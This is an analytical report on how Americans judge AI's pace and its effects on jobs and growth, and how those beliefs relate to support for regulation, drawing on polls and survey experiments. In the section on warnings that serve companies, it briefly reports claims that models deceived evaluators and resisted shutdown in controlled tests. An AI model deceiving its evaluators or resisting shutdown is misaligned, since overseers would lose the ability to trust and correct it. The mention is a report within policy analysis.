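Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would amount to about 1% of all jobs in the sample, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. National statistics may therefore show no job losses even if young programmers can't find work.

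Findings from other studies are mixed. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, says researchers have also found reduced hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations in the UK. Comparisons between exposed and unexposed occupations have the same weakness in any country, because the two groups differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 US study by Gimbel and colleagues, which found that the mix of occupations more and less exposed to AI had stayed broadly stable. But a study of broad effects could miss an effect confined to young people in a few occupations.

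Karger and colleagues also describe a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found similar declines among young workers but no strong link to whether their employer had adopted AI. This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI for the whole gap. It isn't decisive, since a firm may stop hiring juniors before adopting AI because it expects to need fewer of them.

In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), most firms in the bank's district expected few or no AI-related changes in staffing over the next year. But 20% of respondents in Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* said AI now does at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Surveys of staffing plans may miss contractors who lose clients this way.

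### Effects on growth so far

Karger and colleagues say AI's overall effect on the economy is still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. They put growth in total factor productivity at about 1% a year over the five years to 2025. By comparison, they say the computer boom of the late 1990s may have added about 0.65 percentage points a year. But a five-year average would barely show a gain that began in 2024 or 2025, and AI could be raising productivity while something else lowers it.

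Workers' reports suggest a modest gain. According to The FRED Blog, the share of all work hours that people say AI saves them rose from 1.6% in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, that would have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. People tend to overestimate the time AI saves them, so the true figure may well be lower, but the method also leaves out work that nobody would have attempted without AI.

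Public doubts about AI's effect on economic growth mostly fit the evidence so far. It is reasonable to admire AI's mathematical proofs and still doubt that it has made the country much richer.

### Twenty years of forecasts and three years of data

Payroll data contradict the belief that AI has already destroyed a large share of American jobs, but most polls don't ask about that. McClain and colleagues asked about the period up to 2044, and the data on jobs since ChatGPT's release cover only about three and a half years, so it is too early to judge whether the public's main expectation is correct.

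It would also be premature to say the public expects job losses too early, because people who say there will be fewer jobs within 20 years haven't said when the losses will start. Steady employment so far should lower their confidence only slightly. For example, someone might give large losses by 2044 a 60% chance, and think that healthy employment in 2026 is 80% likely if those losses are coming and 95% likely if they aren't. Seeing healthy employment in 2026 should then lower their estimate from 60% to 56%.

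The wording may prevent a clear answer even in 2044. "AI will lead to fewer jobs" could mean fewer than today or fewer than there would have been without AI. If the population grows, the country could have more jobs than it does now even after losing millions to AI. The public would then be wrong on the first reading and right on the second, but counting jobs can test only the first.

Forecasts of labor force participation avoid part of this problem because the government publishes the rate every month, though the rate doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of aging. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the public's median forecast for the beginning of 2030 was 62.0%, and the economists' was 61.0%. The rate had already fallen to 62% by February 2026. If it keeps falling, this sample of the public will have underestimated the decline, while polls about job losses seem to suggest the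 opposite mistake.

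## Misjudging AI and public support for policy

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI more. Telling people that AI will threaten jobs sooner has not noticeably changed which policies they support, so wrong beliefs about AI's pace may have little effect on how much regulation voters want. Those beliefs could still affect which rules voters prefer and how people prepare for changes in their work.

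### What voters say they want

The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, conducted the poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. The poll ran from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Respondents could answer "too fast," "about right" or "too slow." Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too fast."

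Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could have rated every goal this highly, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

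These views may have changed less over the year than AI did, but it is hard to be sure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of respondents said "too quickly" in February, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's said "too quickly."

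CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances, but most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. People who think AI is weak seem unlikely to have this worry, though they could still fear an incompetent system that companies have put in charge of too much.

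Polls that force a choice also find majorities for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters chose careful development to manage risks, while two in ten chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that likely voters in a sample of 1,007 preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of alternatives deserves some suspicion, but the result agrees with the other polls.

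### Experiments on AI timelines

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether telling people that job-threatening AI will arrive sooner changes their support for policies. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read about such AI arriving in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The text described experts' predictions that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and rated their worry and their support for several policies.

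*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Taken together, the three warnings did raise concern about unemployment caused by technology, but they did not raise support for any policy.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 8 percentage points, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one of 4 points. Combining the three warned groups lowers the difference that can be detected with an 80% chance to about 6.5 points.

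Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than the nearer dates. That is plausible, but one group can reach statistical significance while another falls just short, even if the two hardly differ.

A more basic limitation is that the warnings only slightly changed participants' estimates of when jobs would be lost. The experiment therefore mostly shows that a short text doesn't persuade people, and it can't show what someone would want after becoming convinced that AI will do their job in 2030. Ignoring the warning about 2026 also wasn't foolish, since payroll records up to June 2026 show no widespread job losses.

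Messages about whether AI is good or bad have had clearer effects. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political speech about the economic effects of AI and automation. In the control group, which read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

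| Speech | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

Even after the optimistic speech, about 61% wanted intervention. Each speech also included policy promises that matched its forecast, and the pessimistic one included a promise to protect workers. Some of the effect may therefore come from hearing a politician offer help rather than from a changed belief about AI.

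Support for specific policies was less predictable. All three speeches raised support for redistribution, education and regulating technology companies by similar, small amounts. But support for a robot tax was higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. Much of this support was shallow. Nearly 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% signed when given a link.

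In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, the economists Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found a similar pattern among 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Their sample was slightly smaller than Menon and Zhang's, so an experiment of this size can detect a large enough effect on policy views.

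People may respond more strongly when they see AI do their own work. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Showing workers these videos comes closer than giving them a forecast to testing whether underrating AI changes the policies people want, because the videos are direct evidence of what AI can do.

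A newer experiment could show whether beliefs and policy views change together. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show each of 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem, and then measure their expectations about jobs and their support for redistribution and regulation. If the videos change expectations but not policy views, that would be much stronger evidence than Menon and Zhang's that the two are only weakly related.

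### Whether doubters want less regulation

Most people who distrust AI's answers want more regulation of AI, although a common argument holds that people who think AI is overhyped will see no need to regulate it. In its March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025, and that 76% trusted AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. At least half of all respondents must therefore hold both views, or about two thirds of those who distrust AI's answers.

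This rules out the strongest version of the argument, but not a weaker one. The other 24% of respondents could all have wanted more regulation, in which case distrust would be associated with somewhat lower demand for regulation. Distrust of AI's answers is also only a rough measure of a low opinion of its abilities.

Demand for regulation seems to depend more on how much harm people expect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expect AI's impact to be very negative say the government has done too little, compared with 57% of those who expect equal amounts of good and harm and 43% of those who expect a very positive impact. But people who expect a very negative impact may well think AI is extremely capable, so these figures can't show how much regulation people want if they think AI is weak.

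Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. In August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, so the parties differed by 12 points in confidence but only 5 points in support for strict regulation.

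Skepticism may have more influence on the kind of regulation people want. Someone who thinks chatbots are unreliable has a good reason to want limits on their use in medicine or hiring, but little reason to worry about an AI that humans can't control. This could be why the public respondents in LEAP thought a major AI-driven disaster much less likely than the experts did. A poll could test the idea by asking the same people how capable they think AI is and which rules they want.

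### What each mistake costs

Underestimating AI is harmful when people need more time to prepare than the warning gives them. According to the AI Policy Institute, in April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, only to a vetted group of defensive partners. This gave them a chance to find and repair weaknesses before such a model was widely available. Organizations that assumed such a model was years away would have had no reason to prepare quickly.

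Safety testing has more clearly fallen behind. By May 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models' time horizons reliably. A rule that applies only above a certain level of ability is hard to enforce if nobody can measure that level. METR's problem was partly due to cost, though, so better forecasts alone would not have solved it.

Individuals can also run out of time to prepare. People who trained before ChatGPT came out for occupations exposed to AI have since entered a weaker job market, although AI may explain only part of the weakness.

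Public underestimation of AI is harder to blame for slow legislation. Voters already want more regulation than they have, so something else must be holding legislation back. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation rarely appear in party platforms or politicians' social media posts. They suggest that parties may see little to gain from an issue that doesn't divide voters, or may think it is too early to take a position.

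Overestimating AI leads people to rely on it when they shouldn't. The best-documented harm from misjudging AI in either direction probably comes from the Oxford medical experiment, where people using chatbots did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition.

People can also support rules because they have an exaggerated idea of the technology. Most of Battiston's respondents overestimated the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and only about 12% came within five robots of the correct number. A tax on robots would therefore raise less money than many of its supporters probably expect. This example doesn't include a law that failed because of the mistaken belief.

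Overestimating AI can also lead to bad career decisions. A 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Driverless taxis have so far spread more slowly than experts, superforecasters or the public predicted. If self-driving trucks also spread slowly, a driver who quits now to avoid being replaced could give up years of income unnecessarily.

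Panic seems a smaller danger, at least from warnings like those in Menon and Zhang's experiment, which barely raised people's worry even when the date they gave was less than three years away. People might react differently if they saw coworkers lose their jobs.

### When a 10% chance is enough

A person can think fast AI progress is unlikely and still have good reason to want to prepare for it. In a hypothetical example, a government can spend $5 billion on retraining and income support in case AI suddenly displaces many workers. Sudden displacement would cost workers $200 billion without the program and $100 billion with it. If progress is slow, the program would save nothing.

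The program is worth its cost if the chance of fast progress multiplied by the saving exceeds $5 billion, so the break-even chance is 5%.

| Chance of fast progress | Expected saving | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion |
| 5% | $5 billion | $5 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |

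Someone who gives fast progress a 10% chance should support the program, even though they think it will probably be unnecessary. If progress is slow, critics will call the money wasted, but slow progress won't prove that the decision was wrong.

A forecasting error changes this decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the break-even point. If the right probability is 50% and the break-even point is between 2% and 10%, someone who estimates 10% will still make the right choice, but someone who estimates 2% won't. A public that underestimates AI by a wide margin could therefore support the same preparations as a well-calibrated one.

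The answer depends heavily on the assumed saving. If the program prevented only a fifth of the loss, it would save $40 billion and the break-even chance would rise to 12.5%, so a 10% chance would no longer justify the program. Almost any program can look worthwhile if its supporters assume a large enough disaster, so they need evidence for the size of the loss and for how much of it the program would prevent.

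Policies also differ in how much risk it takes to justify them. Requiring companies to publish their safety tests would burden them little, so a small chance of fast progress could justify it. Banning the training of more powerful models would give up large benefits if the danger never came, so justifying it would take a much higher probability or a much worse danger. This may partly explain why people with very different views of AI agree that there should be more regulation, since people asked about regulation in general don't have to accept the drawbacks of any particular policy.

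Waiting can be better than acting early if preparation is quick. A government that could set up a program in three months might reasonably watch the employment figures first. The case for starting now is strongest for measures that take years, such as training teachers for new courses.

### Warnings that serve companies

Critics object that warnings about rapid progress benefit the companies that issue them. A claim that AI will soon transform the world helps attract investors and customers, and large companies may welcome expensive safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford. They also argue that talk of future dangers takes attention away from present harm. A Utah teacher who uses AI in her work told the Associated Press she was deeply concerned about its effects on children and wanted more protection for their privacy.

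Supporters of regulation reply that the dangers are already visible. According to the AI Policy Institute's summary of their case, models have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and the abilities that speed up drug discovery also make it easier to launch cyberattacks and build biological weapons. Supporters add that job losses and the demands of data centers strengthen the case for rules, so they see present and future harms as reasons for the same policies.

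Critics are right that companies have an interest in these claims, but how much that matters depends on whether outsiders can check them. Anyone with enough computing power can check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whatever Anthropic stands to gain from it. The company's heavily redacted evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its own research deserves more caution. Some company leaders have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. That is unlikely to attract customers, though it might benefit a company that is already ahead.

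Public worry about AI's future shows little sign of crowding out concern about the present. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers ranked about as high as human control, and most people called limiting environmental harm highly important. But poll respondents can call everything important, while a legislature with time for only one AI bill this year may have to choose between protecting children who use chatbots now and preparing for models that don't exist yet.
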